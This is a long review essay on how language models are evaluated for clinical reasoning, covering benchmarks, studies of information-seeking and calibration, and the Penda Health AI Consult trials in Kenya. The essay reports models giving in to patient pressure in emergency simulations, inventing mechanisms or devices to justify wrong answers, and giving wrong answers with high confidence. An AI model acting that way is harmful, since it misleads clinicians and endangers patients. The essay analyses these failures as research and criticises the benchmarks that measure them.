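Kaul and Khurshid object more generally to treating guidelines, official documents and clinicians' opinions as the correct answers. One of their examples is a published case of a 28-year-old woman who was hospitalised nine times in a year with an inflamed pancreas. Her doctors found a variant in a gene linked to cystic fibrosis. She hadn't been diagnosed with that disease, but they gave her ivacaftor, a drug used to treat it, and the inflammation resolved.

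Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a multiple-choice question about whether ivacaftor would help. They then ran two automatic checks that other researchers had used to validate questions for a test about medicines. In both checks, Google's Gemini model compares the proposed answer with the drug's official label, and both accepted the wrong answer, "ineffective". When they attached the case report, Gemini correctly answered that the drug was effective, with low certainty. It also still rejected the drug for an invented patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol. Gemini could reason its way to the unusual treatment, but a test built with the label as its standard would have marked it down for doing so. (In the original test, pharmacists also checked the questions, and they might have caught this one.)

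Marking criteria written by clinicians don't necessarily capture the judgement they add to written guidance. Kaul and Khurshid found that about 86% of the clinician-written criteria on clinical facts or decisions in HealthBench Professional came directly from a guideline or similar document. They contrast this with large studies in which only about 55% to 60% of care followed guidelines. The two figures measure different things, and earlier evidence suggests that some of the departures in practice are oversights or habits. Still, clinicians seem to rely more on official documents when they write marking criteria than when they treat patients.

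Clinicians also disagree when they mark answers. In the original HealthBench, an OpenAI test of health conversations, pairs of clinicians judged whether 5,105 answers were free of factual errors. According to counts given by Kaul and Khurshid, the two clinicians disagreed on about a quarter of the answers. GPT-4.1, which marks the test, agreed with clinicians about as often as they agreed with one another. Kaul and Khurshid show that GPT-4.1 could have been right every time or only about two-thirds of the time and still produced these figures, because nobody had independently established which answers contained errors.

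They want researchers to test models against what happened to patients, for instance by having them predict the results of randomised trials. Few have done so. Kaul and Khurshid reviewed 789 published evaluations that nominally dealt with treatment and found that 702 used guidelines or human opinion as the standard. The proposal would help most with ordinary treatment choices. Clinicians often depart from protocols for the kinds of patient that trials leave out, and for those patients there may be no trial result to predict, as with the dialysis patient's first litre of fluid.

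### Questions that make the familiar answer wrong

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, 2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in which the usual response is clearly a mistake. The questions draw on the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method stops people from seeing a better one. They follow the style of the American medical licensing exam and require only knowledge that a medical graduate should have.

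In one question, a patient who was born without a brain and takes blood thinners has become less alert. The correct choice is to gather more information, but a head scan is tempting because exam questions often pair blood thinners and reduced alertness with bleeding in the brain. In another, the blood pressure reading is unreliable because it comes from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 suggested using a nonexistent special cuff to repeat the measurement on the forehead.

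Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best models available in December 2024 scored between 48% and 52%. Several models did no better than guessing, and some trained specifically for medicine scored close to zero. Kim and colleagues concluded that clinics should use language models cautiously because the models are too inflexible.

That result is already out of date. In January 2026, several of the same researchers repeated the test with newer models that reason step by step before answering. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast also matched the physicians to within the margin of error. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably right on 55% and reliably wrong on 25%.

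The comparison group was still the same five physicians, whose true average could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 75%. Some of the newer models may also have trained on the questions, which are public and included in *Medmarks* (2026), an open collection of medical tests for language models. But models without step-by-step reasoning continued to do badly, which suggests that the reasoning made much of the difference. Qi and colleagues might therefore have found higher scores with reasoning switched on.

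Older results show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports that when researchers changed the answer options in medical questions, accuracy fell by 36.8 percentage points for GPT-4o but only 8.8 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. In August 2025, *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* argued that models fail at clinical inference even when they have the relevant knowledge, and that making them larger wouldn't be enough to fix this. The retest by Shidara and colleagues doesn't refute that claim, because it used different tasks, but it is a reason not to assume that any such failure is permanent.

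*MedEinst* (2026) examines mistakes on diagnostic cases that contain a decisive piece of evidence against the obvious answer. Some models never mentioned the evidence, and others mentioned it but then ignored it. More advanced models, such as GPT-5, sometimes invented a mechanism to make the evidence fit the wrong diagnosis. A supervising clinician could find this harder to spot than an omission, because the answer would appear to account for the evidence.

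The questions that Kim and colleagues wrote are also easier than most bedside decisions in one respect, because a single fact settles each one once somebody takes it seriously, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. Deciding how much fluid to give the dialysis patient, by contrast, means weighing her low blood pressure, which is a reason to give more, against her failed kidneys, which are a reason for caution. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found that training models on medical material improved their exam scores without a matching improvement on more realistic clinical tasks, where even the leading general models had significant gaps.

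### Choosing what to do next

Two prominent studies tested management reasoning, which means deciding what to do for a patient, as distinct from naming the disease. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Goh and colleagues had 92 physicians work through five written cases. Half could use GPT-4, first released in March 2023, along with their usual resources, such as medical reference sites. The other half had only the usual resources. Graders scored each answer against a list of points that experts had drawn up, without knowing which group the answer came from.

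Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on average than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so part of the improvement may have come from thinking for longer. GPT-4 on its own scored about the same as the physicians who used it.

In *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues reported a far larger difference for o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The model's median score on management cases was in the high 80s, compared with 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for physicians using GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with their usual resources. But Brodeur and colleagues used the same five cases as Goh and colleagues and took the comparison scores from that earlier trial, so the two studies aren't independent evidence about how well physicians manage patients. If the five cases suited language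 models, both results would be affected.

Marking against a list also rewards thoroughness. A model can easily mention every test and precaution, while a busy physician may write down only the main steps. That could explain some of o1-preview's lead over the physicians. It's a less convincing explanation for the lead over GPT-4, which can also write at length, so the improvement between the two models is probably real.

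Brodeur and colleagues also used the records of 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Given only the information available at triage, the model gave the exact diagnosis or something very close to it for about 67% of patients. Two experienced physicians working from the same text did so for 55% and 50%. These records are more realistic than a case written for a test, but the task was diagnosis. A model that correctly diagnosed sepsis in the dialysis patient would still have to decide how much fluid to give her.

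### Who selected the facts

Whoever writes a case has already done some of the clinician's work. Qi and colleagues included clinical details only where they mattered to the decision, and none of their 36 main cases gave the patient's age or sex. A model can therefore safely treat any clinical detail in these cases, such as how long the patient was free of disease, as relevant. In the Kenyan study, doctors first removed cases that were incomplete or otherwise unsuitable, but a nurse in a clinic can't exclude patients who are hard to describe. Even Kim and colleagues' misleading questions have this weakness, because they contain the decisive fact, although it is hidden behind a tempting answer.

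A test author might describe the dialysis patient in a short paragraph that mentions her failed kidneys, her shortened session on Tuesday and her warm hands. In a hospital, the kidney failure might be recorded in an old letter among hundreds of pages, the shortened session in the dialysis unit's own system, and the warm hands nowhere. Somebody has to think to feel her hands and ask about Tuesday's session. The written case tests whether a model can weigh these facts once it has them, but not whether it would have looked for them.

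Physicians get the same text as the models, so this doesn't make comparisons on written cases unfair. If anything, the format puts physicians at a disadvantage, because they can't examine anyone. But the results apply best when a doctor has examined the patient and types a summary into a chatbot, because the doctor then selects the facts, as the test author did. They apply less well when a model drafts orders directly from the record, where the important facts may be hard to find or missing.

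## Noticing what is missing and revising a judgement

To find out that the invented dialysis patient's last session was cut short, somebody has to notice that the record doesn't show how it went, and then ask. The answer might change how much fluid seems sensible, or it might not be enough to decide, in which case the honest reply is that nobody can tell yet. Researchers have tested language models on each of these steps, but usually on only one or two at a time.

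### Seeing that a fact is absent

A gap in the record is easy to detect if someone has already written down the question. The cancer software that Al-Dajani and colleagues built returns "unknown" when the notes don't answer an item on its list. A model given only the notes and an open request for advice has no such list.

If a model's output did reflect missing information, its stated confidence should be low at the start of a consultation and rise as the facts come in. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, tested this on 583 cases, some written as conversations between a doctor and a patient and some adapted from licensing exam questions. They revealed each case in stages, from a single sentence or exchange up to the whole story, and asked models for a diagnosis at each stage. They compared 27 ways of measuring confidence, including asking the model for a figure,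 reading the probabilities it assigned to its own words, and checking whether repeated answers agreed. The results were unstable. Some methods that ask the model to rate itself did comparatively well on the conversations but much worse on the exam cases.

Ren and colleagues think part of the trouble is that a diagnosis can fit everything known so far while the decisive fact is still missing. In their example, a patient's stomach pain, nausea and slight fever fit appendicitis. Appendicitis becomes less likely once he mentions that he has watery diarrhoea and that his wife and daughter fell ill after the same restaurant lunch.

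The paper's own method, MedConf, looks up a profile of the suspected disease in reference material. The model then sorts the symptoms in the profile into those the patient has, those the patient's account contradicts and those nobody has mentioned. The confidence score depends on all three groups. MedConf beat the other methods on two models and three sets of cases. In effect, it supplies the list of questions that an open request lacks. But the list comes from a typical case of the disease, so a profile of sepsis would prompt a check for fever and probably not a question about whether Tuesday's dialysis had ended early.

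Models don't always do worse than doctors when information is limited. In the Boston emergency cases that Brodeur and colleagues used, o1-preview diagnosed patients better than two physicians did at triage, when the least was known. allenlimd points out in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the gap was no longer statistically significant by admission, when the full set of tests was available. So the model seems to have been good at naming likely diagnoses from very little information, which is useful at triage but is a different skill from identifying the one missing fact that would settle the diagnosis.

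### Asking for it

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases in which they have to request the facts. Each case has three rounds, covering the first outpatient visit, the first week in hospital and the planning of long-term treatment. In every round, the model gets a short description, requests one piece of information at a time, and then commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. Another model marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marking against an experienced haematologist's.

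Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score of the 32 models tested, at 68.1%. The average was 56.3%. The models asked for less as the cases went on.

| Round | Requests per case | Share of available information obtained | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outpatient visit | 7.5 | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| 2. First week in hospital | 4.2 | 56.7% | 55.1% |
| 3. Long-term treatment | 1.8 | 25.7% | 51.2% |

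The drop between the first two rounds is harmless, because the models still obtained the same share of what was available. The third round is more worrying, because several models made only one or two requests before answering and did not read the genetic results that determine which treatment suits the patient.

Models that obtained more of the available information also scored higher (a correlation of 0.69 across the 32 models). Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is a failure to seek information rather than a lack of medical knowledge. They may be right, but stronger models could be better at both requesting information and interpreting it. A more direct test would be to give the models the results they hadn't requested and measure how much their scores rose. A doctor who doesn't request every result isn't necessarily making a mistake, since tests cost money and take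 time. No haematologist was assessed in the same way, so we don't know how much of the information a good one would have requested.

The models' written reasoning rarely showed the problem. Braitsch and colleagues scored 1,008 reasoning texts on a scale designed for clinicians' reasoning, and 91.1% reached the level proposed as high quality. The researchers identified an error, such as stopping the search too early, in only 8.8% of the texts. The texts explained well what the models had found, but readers can't easily tell from a good explanation which results a model never requested.

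A simulation study from the Wharton School had more favourable results. Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, connected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to BodyInteract, a training program with virtual patients who can get worse if treatment is slow. The model could talk to the patient, examine them, order tests and start treatment, and it worked from screenshots, scans and lung sounds as well as text. The researchers ran it 60 times on each of four cases and compared these runs with 14,691 from student accounts and one per case by an experienced emergency physician.

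On the three hospital cases (pneumonia, stroke and heart failure), the model stabilised the patient in 95.0% of runs and the students in 89.3%. The model took 303 seconds on average, compared with 484 for the students. The final diagnosis was right in 83% of the model's runs and 84% of the students'. The model was faster partly because the researchers' software let it press any button directly, while people had to search through menus. The physician ran out of time on the heart failure case after spending most of it navigating those menus.

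The model carried out only 22.2% of the recommended steps for talking to the patient, compared with 61.9% for the students. In the pneumonia case, the physician began by talking to the patient, whereas the model usually started several treatments first. But the model's tests cost more, averaging $660 per run on the two cases that the physician completed, compared with $346 for the physician's.

The simulator may have encouraged this, since users can finish a case while skipping most of the conversation. Meincke and colleagues suggest that developers could require a minimum amount of conversation. The simulator also made asking easier than it is in a clinic, because it listed the possible questions in a menu. Braitsch and colleagues' models had to come up with their own requests, and 17.2% were invalid. For the dialysis patient, a model that behaved as Gemini did would probably order another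 lactate test promptly. It would be less likely to ask her what she means by avoiding intensive care, which no test can show.

### Weighing the answer

Suppose somebody does ask, and learns that Tuesday's session ended an hour early. Good doctors would differ on how much that should count against giving the full 2,100 ml, and no textbook gives the answer. Medical educators developed the script concordance test for this kind of question. Examinees read a case and an option they are considering, then learn a new fact and rate how much it counts for or against the option on a five-point scale from −2 to +2.

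There is no single right answer. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, explain that experienced clinicians first take the test individually, and that their answers become the marking key. The credit for an answer is the number of experts who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. With an invented panel of ten, the question about the dialysis patient might work out like this:

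| The shortened session makes the full volume... | Experts choosing it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2: strongly contraindicated | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| −1: contraindicated | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| 0: neither more nor less indicated | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| +1: indicated | 0 | 0 |
| +2: strongly indicated | 0 | 0 |

An examinee's score is their average credit across all the questions, given as a percentage. Someone who always gives the most common answer scores 100%, but the ten experts would average about 77% on this question (six score 1, three score 0.5 and one scores 0.17). A model could therefore outscore the typical panel member by reliably giving the most common answer, without being any better at weighing a case.

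A high score shows that someone interprets new facts as most of the panel would. Fournier and colleagues infer from this that the person is reasoning well, and they cite evidence that questions on which experts differ somewhat are better at separating experienced from inexperienced examinees. So the scores reflect something people gain from practice. But examinees aren't marked against what happened to patients. If three experts chose −2 because they had seen dialysis patients' lungs fill with fluid, they might be right, and an examinee who agreed with them would still get only half credit. A panel of the Tanzanian clinicians who overdiagnosed malaria would have given full credit to examinees who overdiagnosed it too.

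McCoy and colleagues published the best-known study of language models on these tests in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The study used 750 questions from ten collections in several countries and specialties, according to a summary, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that the models often did worse than senior residents, and attributes this to overconfidence. Overconfidence lowers scores in this format because an answer of −2 or +2 earns little credit when most of the panel chose −1 or +1.

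That result is a reason for caution about exam scores, on which the same kinds of model did far better. But it is over a year old. The public questions have since become one of the 30 tests in *Medmarks*, so newer models may have trained on them, as they may have on Kim and colleagues' questions.

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) adapted the format to real emergency patients. Physicians wrote 194 cases from hospital notes. Each case lists up to five possible diagnoses and presents new evidence in steps, such as a test result or a scan. At each step, the examinee says how the evidence affects the diagnosis being considered. The reference answers came from two emergency physicians who answered independently and a third who settled their disagreements.

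The two physicians gave exactly the same answer only 52.6% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, most of which were between 0.65 and 0.69, because Mehandru and colleagues scored the models with a weighted kappa. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a near miss is penalized less than a large one. If a physician answers +2, a model's answer of +1 gets a quarter of the penalty that −2 would. The 52.6% counts only exact matches, so +1 and −2 would be equally wrong.

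A fairer comparison uses the final ranking of the possible diagnoses, for which Mehandru and colleagues give rank correlations for both groups. The two physicians' rankings correlated with each other at 0.77, and the best model's ranking correlated with the agreed answers at 0.63. On this measure, the models agreed with the physicians less than the physicians agreed with each other, though the comparison includes only two physicians.

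The models improved when they also received a physician's explanation of what the evidence meant. GPT-5.2 with step-by-step reasoning put the right diagnosis first in 70.1% of cases without the explanations and in 85.6% with them. The explanations contained no new facts about the patient. In one, the physician pointed out that a fast pulse can simply reflect fever or dehydration. This suggests that the models often lacked a sense of how much a finding should count, which is close to what experienced clinicians add. But Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge that some explanations partly revealed the answer, for example by calling a diagnosis the least likely.

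Step-by-step reasoning didn't help on these cases. GPT-5.2 did about as well with it as without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the diagnoses slightly worse with it. Such reasoning did seem to help with Kim and colleagues' misleading exam questions, but each of those depended on a single fact. Careful deduction helps less when a finding shifts the odds only a little.

Mehandru and colleagues' reference answers are also less reliable than those of a standard script concordance test. Fournier and colleagues recommend panels of 10 to 20 members and advise against linking questions in a developing case, because a mistake on one can affect the next. Mehandru and colleagues linked their questions to resemble real emergency work, and had only three physicians on their panel. With so few, a model can lose marks for an answer that some members of a larger panel might have given.

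### Changing a judgement

In the blood cancer cases, models started with a wrong or only partly right diagnosis 323 times and had fully corrected it by the last round in 34% of those. They started with the right diagnosis 307 times, and in 51% of those Braitsch and colleagues no longer gave the diagnosis full marks by the end. The 51% overstates how often models abandoned a correct diagnosis, because the last round required a more exact answer than the first, and most of these models still named the right broad disease but missed the subtype.

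Some models corrected themselves far more often than others. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early mistakes and Claude Opus 4.6 seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B, an open model, corrected one of 14. The numbers are small, but language models don't seem bound to stick with a first diagnosis.

These cases can't show why a model keeps its earlier view, because the model has both the evidence and its own earlier answer. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, separated the two. They used the records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At several points in each patient's stay, a model estimated the risk that the patient would need one within 24 hours. They always gave the model the patient's current state, and sometimes added its own previous estimate.

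Giving the model the earlier estimate made its new one less accurate in 46.2% of comparisons and more accurate in 30.3%. Zeng and Zhang then changed only the earlier estimate, keeping the patient's data the same. When they raised the earlier estimate from 10% to 90%, the new one rose by an average of 26.2 percentage points. When they repeated the experiment on a second group of patients, asking for the risk of needing a vasopressor, the new estimate rose by 24.5 points.

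Some shift toward an earlier estimate would be reasonable. A doctor who takes over a patient and hears from a colleague that the risk is 90% should take it seriously, because the colleague may have noticed something that isn't in the notes. Here the number was made up, but the model couldn't have learned that from the prompt, so the 26-point shift alone doesn't prove that it reasoned badly. The first comparison is stronger evidence, because the earlier estimates there were the model's own and still did more harm than good. A hospital that stored such estimates in the record could cause the same problem by accident, since the model would read yesterday's estimate along with today's blood tests.

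Zeng and Zhang also did the reverse, keeping the earlier estimate fixed and changing the evidence about the patient's breathing. The model raised its estimate of the risk nearly every time the evidence pointed to worsening, and lowered it in about 87% to 92% of cases when the evidence pointed to improvement. Adding irrelevant information had no effect. However, strong evidence of worsening raised the estimated risk by 45 points, while equally strong evidence of improvement lowered it by only 26. This is partly because a risk that starts at 30% has more room to rise than to fall, but a difference remained after the researchers corrected for that. Leaning towards caution may be sensible in intensive care, but it could also keep a recovering patient in a closely monitored bed for longer than necessary.

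Telling the model to look at the evidence first, or not to anchor on the earlier figure, didn't solve the problem. Accepting a revision only when the breathing measurements supported it made revisions less frequent but more reliable.

The main model, Qwen3-8B, is small and open, and it was bad at the task even without earlier estimates. Given one patient who would need a ventilator and one who wouldn't, it assigned the higher risk to the correct patient about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model this inaccurate may rely more on any number it is given. The researchers repeated the comparison with and without earlier estimates on eight open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The earlier estimates increased the average error in all eight, by between 0.4 and 3.6 percentage points, and larger models weren't consistently less affected.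 Whether this applies to the much stronger models that companies now sell to hospitals is unknown.

A model can also change its answer because of pressure rather than evidence. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) simulates emergency visits in which the patient presses for something the model ought to refuse. To check the automatic scoring, two physicians read 95 of the conversations, drawn from 19 models, and judged that the model had given in in about 45% of them. This figure describes only the checking sample, not the overall rate. The physicians almost always agreed with each other, so the sample at least shows that models often gave in and that this is easy to recognise. The clinicians who set aside a POLST form because a bystander or relative insisted also yielded to pressure, but a clinical team usually knows when it has yielded and can record why.

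### Admitting that the answer is unknown

When there isn't enough information to decide, the right response may be to say so and call someone. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested this with 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Each model had to choose an option and give its level of confidence.

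| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Chose a wrong answer with over 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 82.8% |

GPT-5 declined to answer only half as often as the older GPT-4o, but it made the fewest confident mistakes. Its average confidence was 81% on the original questions, close to its accuracy of 83%, and dropped to 69% on the altered ones, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. A clinician who saw the confidence figure would therefore get some warning from GPT-5, and almost none from Llama-3-8B, whose average confidence was 97%.

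The test removed the right answer from the options but kept all the facts about the patient, although Tahermazandarani and colleagues describe it as a test of missing clinical information. A model that worked out the correct drug and didn't find it among the options had no true answer to choose, since it couldn't truthfully say that the case lacked information. The test shows that models tend to pick something even when every option is poor. A test closer to clinical practice would delete a fact, such as the date of the patient's last dialysis, and check whether the model still gave a volume in millilitres.

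The researchers also added warnings to the intact questions, for instance that the details might be incomplete. Accuracy and confidence barely changed. They count this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but no detail was missing, so keeping the same answer was often right.

Another common safeguard is to ask a model the same question several times and trust the answer if it doesn't change. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) asked Qwen3-8B questions in the style of the American licensing exam, eight times each. All eight answers agreed immediately on 746 questions, and on 100 of those (13.4%) they were wrong. Repetition catches errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but not a mistake that the model learned in training and makes every time.

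Wang and colleagues then had the system search for evidence against its own unanimous answers and try again. Wrong answers changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of attempts, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% for right answers. Looking for counter-evidence is therefore a useful check, but most of the wrong answers did not change. They tested only three small open models, so stronger models may share fewer of these errors.

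Meincke and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in the Wharton simulation. During each run, Gemini assigned a probability to each of four diagnoses, and the researchers report that these probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that they matched how often the model was right. When Gemini gave the true diagnosis a probability of 60% or more, it would have been correct every time. This is true by definition, because the four probabilities add up to 100%, so a true diagnosis with more than 50% must be the model's first choice.

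A proper check would group the runs by the probability the model gave its favoured diagnosis and count how often that diagnosis was right. A doctor at the bedside sees only the favoured diagnosis and doesn't know the true one. The published grouping doesn't show how often Gemini was 90% sure of a wrong diagnosis. Meincke and colleagues do warn against taking their result to mean that language models are well calibrated in general.

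The pneumonia case shows that misplaced confidence can be hard to identify. Gemini chose the reference diagnosis in 55% of its runs, compared with 94% for the students, often choosing sepsis instead. Its stated reasoning was that the patient had sepsis caused by pneumonia, a defensible reading of his test results. The simulator accepted only one diagnosis as correct, although the two overlapped.

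### A chatbot that sent emergencies home

Mistakes in recognising urgency are most dangerous when no clinician is involved. In 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues published a stress test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health chatbot, in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mehandru and colleagues' summary, the chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that it advised less urgent care than the patients needed. Some of these patients had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and others were close to respiratory failure. The chatbot advised them to see someone within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

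In response, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera argued that the failures came from the format of the test and not the model's ability, because exam-style questions are fundamentally different from how people use a medical chatbot. Someone at home can describe a symptom in their own words, answer a follow-up question and mention an hour later that the symptom has got worse. If the test allowed none of this, the 52% isn't a good estimate of how often the chatbot would fail real users.

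Real conversations could also be harder. A frightened person may leave out the decisive symptom, and the advice then depends on whether the chatbot asks about it. The exam-style test may therefore overstate one risk and miss another. Neither the original figure nor the critique shows how often a person with an emergency would get the right advice in a normal conversation.

The models that Mehandru and colleagues tested on emergency department records tended to make the opposite mistake, which the researchers describe as over-triage. On their measure of whether a model handled the whole visit correctly, GPT-5.2 scored 87% for patients who were urgent or needed admission, but 37% for the less urgent ones. The patients in these records had already decided to come to hospital, and a clinician had examined them and written the notes. ChatGPT Health's users are still deciding whether to go, and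 the chatbot has only the information they give it.

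## What happens when models advise in real clinics

Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has built a language model called AI Consult into its electronic record. The model works only from what a busy clinician typed during the visit. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship and then see patients on their own. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour.

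### From a button to a traffic light

Penda began with simpler software, using decision trees in the record from 2019 to give reminders for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from the national level of about 40% to over 90%, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). But the trees covered few of the situations clinicians met each day.

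In February 2024, Penda added a button that sent the notes on a visit to an OpenAI model for comment. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026, *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*). Clinicians tended to skip the button when a case looked familiar. Any tool that people have to ask for help has this weakness, because a clinician who has overlooked something may well think the case is familiar.

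The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 runs without anyone asking:

1. The clinical officer fills in a field, such as the complaint, the notes, the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves to another.
2. This triggers the software to send everything typed so far, without the patient's name, to the model GPT-4o. The accompanying prompt summarises the relevant guidelines and gives examples of what deserves each colour.
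3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge.
5. The officer changes the entry or leaves it alone. A change triggers another check.

Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward.

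The developers also had to decide how readily the software should flag missing information. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history often did too. Korom and colleagues say these alerts were not unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too drastic a change in how clinicians worked, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Even when a model detects that a fact is missing, the clinic may decide that staff don't have time to collect it.

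When staff do act on a flag, the model can help them find something that wasn't in the record. Njeri thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. She then got a yellow flag with advice to check his heart, because his recorded heart rate was high. She listened and heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. This is a single success in a news story, and Njeri says that about half of the recommendations are helpful.

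### Fewer errors in the notes

In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits to these clinics. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After an introductory month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply about 29 diagnostic errors per 100 visits with the tool and 35 without it, and about 49 treatment errors per 100 visits with it and 57 without it.

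OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and employed several of the authors. Random assignment and blind rating give some protection against bias. Two raters judging the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa was 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). Such disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference between the groups than to create a false one.

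A bigger problem is that the raters saw only the notes. The largest improvement was in taking the patient's history, where errors fell by 32%. A clinician who asked the right questions but didn't write down the answers would have looked the same as one who never asked. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from clinicians writing down more of what they were already doing.

Clinicians also had to be persuaded to act on the alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert still showing. The software ran silently for the comparison group, so Penda could calculate the same share for them. At first, it was 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda then coached clinicians and told each one how their share compared with their colleagues', and the share fell to 20% in the group that could see the alerts.

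This measure counts a clinician who rejects an alert for a good reason the same as one who never read it. Penda judged the red alerts to be mostly sound, and the physicians found diagnostic errors more often in visits left in red for diagnosis (46%) than in those left in green (21%). But they found no such error in more than half of the visits left in red, so pressure to clear the alerts could lead clinicians to give up some correct diagnoses along with the mistaken ones.

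Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit. Among those seen by clinicians with AI Consult, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether patients did better when their clinicians used AI Consult, which still ran on GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. A statistician randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it.

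The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians judged each event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the difference reversed, and the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjusting for the clinic is reasonable because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. Zimmerman, for example, treated 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group but under 9% of the others. Michigan Public's report of a 23% decrease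 in treatment failures refers to the adjusted odds, not to the number of patients whose treatment failed.

Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI Consult's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients, which does not establish a benefit. Deaths and hospital admissions do not establish one either, since they were similar with the tool (14 patients) and without it (17 patients).

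The notes did improve again. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the note were about 70% higher with AI Consult.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and considered about 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases, so clinicians must have followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of those. Presumably the panel often objected to clinicians leaving out part of the advice. As with the blood pressure deviations that the committee reviewed, clinicians may have had reasons they did not record.

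### Why patients may not have done better

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious for a tool that only gives advice. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial's size explains why the result is uncertain, but it isn't evidence that a larger trial would find an improvement.

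Many patients would also have recovered whatever the clinician did, as Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Raters in the earlier study found treatment errors in about half of visits to the same clinics, yet only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most of what physicians count as errors in the notes apparently doesn't cause a failure within two weeks.

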